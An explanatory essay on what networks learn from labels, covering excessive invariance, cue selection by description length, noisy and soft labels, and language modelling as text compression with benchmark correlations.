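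Training a network to withstand small changes to its input can make it ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to the opposite attack, in which a small change alters the true label but not the network's answer. This kind of robustness depends on someone's choice of which changes shouldn't matter, and that choice can be wrong.

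### Which cue a network learns first

As with the colour and shape rules earlier, the cue that gives the shortest description depends on the number of labels. If a cue costs L bits to learn and each label then takes c bits, a complex cue should replace a simple one, according to Marty and colleagues, once the number of labels exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{c_{\text{simple}} - c_{\text{complex}}}$$

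The formula predicts that networks will stop using a simple cue sooner if it is noisier, and will need more labels to start using a complex cue if it is harder to learn.

To test this, they estimated how hard each cue was to learn separately. They shuffled all the other cues so that only one could predict the label, then added up how far a network's loss exceeded its final level as the amount of data increased. Next, they trained networks on the unshuffled data and shuffled one cue at a time in the test images. The network relied on the cue whose shuffling reduced accuracy the most.

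In one experiment, a digit's colour gave the right label 75% of the time and its shape always did. Knowing the colour therefore saved 0.189 bits per label, and knowing the shape saved 1 bit. The networks relied on colour when they had few labels and on shape when they had more, so extra data made them more reliable.

Another experiment had the opposite result. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so the shape saved only 0.390 bits per label. They then coloured each digit according to its final label, with the colours swapped between two hidden environments. A watermark at the edge of the image came from one set of 50 patterns in the first environment and a different set of 50 in the second. Neither the colour nor the watermark alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it, because the watermark reveals the environment and the label is the exclusive-or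 of colour and environment.

Learning 100 watermarks takes a lot of data. The networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to colour and watermark with more, which would fail in any environment with new watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network from relying on unreliable cues. That seems right as an explanation, but it is hard to use as advice, because knowing when to stop adding data requires knowing which cue is reliable, and anyone who knows that could remove the other cues instead.

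The theory also assumes that a network switches abruptly from one cue to another, whereas the real networks changed gradually and used both for a while. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the images were plain digits. A "simple" cue here means one that this kind of network learns quickly. The close match between predicted and observed switches shows that the code lengths for separate cues predict which cue a network will use, but measuring those lengths still requires training networks.

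### Labels with mistakes in them

The flipped labels in the watermark experiment are mistakes, since the digit hasn't changed. A classifier that reads the shape perfectly gets every digit right but matches only 85% of the labels. One that uses colour and watermark matches every label, so it gets 15% of the digits wrong. It compresses the labels better, saving 1 bit per label instead of 0.390, because it has also learned the mistakes.

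Whether this happens depends on whether the input shows which labels are wrong. Suppose an input fully determines the true answer, yes or no with equal probability, and one label in ten is wrong:

| Which labels are wrong | I(X;Y) (bits) | Wrong answers from the best compressor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% |
| A random tenth | 0.531 | 0% |
| All those in a recognisable tenth of cases | 1 | 10% |

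Random labelling mistakes lower I(X;Y), because Alice has to tell Bob where they are. But the most probable label for every input is still the true one, so a classifier can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. Alice doesn't have to send corrections for predictable mistakes if the classifier makes them too. If the labels are wrong in a recognisable tenth of cases, a classifier that always favours the truth with a confidence of 0.9 saves 0.531 bits per label, and one that copies the mistakes saves 1 bit. If the pattern of mistakes takes 500 bits to learn, copying it shortens the message once there are more than about 1,070 labels.

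Predictable mistakes can even raise the mutual information. Suppose the nine-in-ten test is meant to predict a disease, and the labels should come from a careful examination. With correct labels, I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. If a clerk copies the test results into the label column instead, 10% of the labels are wrong, but the test predicts them perfectly and I(X;Y) rises to 1 bit. A classifier can then reach a cross-entropy of zero, even on new labels copied the same way, without predicting the disease any better than before.

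Asking a second person to label the same cases exposes random mistakes, because the two sets of labels will sometimes differ. If both people make the same predictable mistakes, their labels agree and the data look clean.

Test sets have the same problem. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors. To score much above 93%, a model would have to reproduce mistakes in the answer key, either by memorizing them or by learning what kinds of mistakes the question writers make.

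### Labels that are too small

Even correct labels may contain too little information for a network to learn much about its inputs from them. A label chosen from K classes carries at most log2 K bits, which is less than 10 even for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A photograph labelled "dog" also shows where the dog is, what it is doing and what else is in the room, but learning these details helps the network compress the labels only if it helps to predict "dog".

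The gradient also shrinks as the predictions improve. Once the network gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that label's raw output has a size of only 0.01, and a better prediction can save at most 0.0145 bits on that example. If the network reached this point by using the background or a planted pixel, further training does little to make it learn the shape.

An ordinary *hard label* names one class. People can also give a *soft label*, which assigns a probability to every class, such as 0.7 for dog, 0.25 for wolf and 0.05 for fox. With ten classes and probabilities in steps of a tenth, there are 92,378 possible soft labels, so each could carry up to 16.5 bits.

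Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, compare the two by counting how many questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?" a set of labels can answer. Here x, y and z are examples or typical members of a class. For n examples and K classes there are $3\binom{n+K}{3}$ such questions. Hard labels answer n(K−1) + n²(1−1/K) of them and soft labels answer Kn(K+n−2)/2. For a few sizes, this gives:

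| Examples | Classes | Answered by hard labels | Answered by soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.18% | 0.98% |

Soft labels have by far the largest advantage over hard labels when there are many classes and few examples of each. Sucholutsky and colleagues call the two comparable when there are many examples and few classes, meaning that both shares shrink at the same rate. With ten classes, soft labels still determine the answers to over five times as many questions. The answers overlap, so these counts aren't bits of mutual information.

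The advantage of soft labels should also fade for a simpler reason. If a soft label gives the true probabilities p(y|x), a hard label is a single random draw from them. Expected cross-entropy is lowest at p(y|x) with either kind, so soft labels don't change the goal. They save the learner from averaging over many draws, which matters less when it already has many.

Sucholutsky and colleagues trained image classifiers on several kinds of label for CIFAR-10. With 80 examples per class, cross-entropy was 1.80 with hard labels and 1.67 with soft labels that averaged about 50 people's choices. But spreading a fixed share of the probability evenly over the other classes, which adds no information about the image, lowered it to 1.71. With 8 examples per class, the figures were 2.20 for hard labels, 2.15 for averaged choices and 2.13 for even spreading. Much of the gain therefore probably came from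 making the networks less confident. Results on unfamiliar images are better evidence that the content of soft labels matters, because the advantage of soft labels over hard labels grew as the images became less like the training data.

Soft labels take more work to collect than hard labels. Sucholutsky and colleagues assume they take K times as much, and find that asking only about the few most relevant classes often gives a better balance between work and information gained. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) finds that people who have already chosen a class need only add how probable the other classes are relative to each other. For example, someone who has answered "dog" could add that if the animal isn't a dog, it is more likely to be a wolf than a fox.

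### Text as its own labels

A language model gets its labels without annotators. The input is the text so far, and the label is the next token. Because each label then becomes part of the next input, the code lengths of the labels add up to the code length of the complete text:

$$-\log_2 q(x_1,\dots,x_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 q(x_t|x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

So compressing the labels is the same task as losslessly compressing the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a label can carry up to 16.6 bits, and a page of text has hundreds of labels. Predicting the next token may depend on grammar in one place and on arithmetic or the plot of a novel in another, so a model that has learned one cue can still save bits by learning others.

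The number of bits isn't enough by itself, since a model learns nothing from random bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* suggests that the higher epiplexity of text helps explain why training on it transfers to more kinds of task than training on images.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measured how well 80 language models compress text from July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The text came from 14 categories, including fiction, news, scientific papers and computer code. The best model compressed the text to 6.0% of its original size on average, or about 0.48 bits per byte. It compressed C++ code to 3.2% and English fiction to 9.2%. Models that compressed technical text better tended to have higher MMLU scores, with a rank correlation of −0.884 between compressed size and score.

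The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that compression causes ability. Larger models usually do better at both, and in Tan and colleagues' fit, size alone accounted for 91.5% of the variation in compression. The kind of text a model compresses well also matters. Models that did better on code than their overall compression predicted were no more likely than others to do so on news. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported correlations of about −0.95 between bits per character and average benchmark scores for 31 models, using text from the same area as each group of benchmarks.

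Both comparisons leave out the bits needed to send the model. At 16 bits per weight, sending the best compressor in *Uncheatable Eval* would take about 500 billion bits, far more than the test text. Huang and colleagues point out that this overhead becomes negligible if two people use the same model to send enough text.

They also concentrate on models that have only learned to predict text, before any further training to follow instructions or solve problems, which can change ability a great deal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies compare their progress by perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with a counterexample. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost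 the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference in scores arose after the models had learned to predict text.

Text also contains its writers' mistakes. Suppose 80% of the pages that mention a certain battle give the wrong year and 20% give the right one. The shortest code assigns these years probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and takes 0.72 bits on average. A model that assigns 0.99 to the right year and 0.01 to the wrong one needs 5.3 bits on average, although it is the better source for someone who wants to know the year of the battle.
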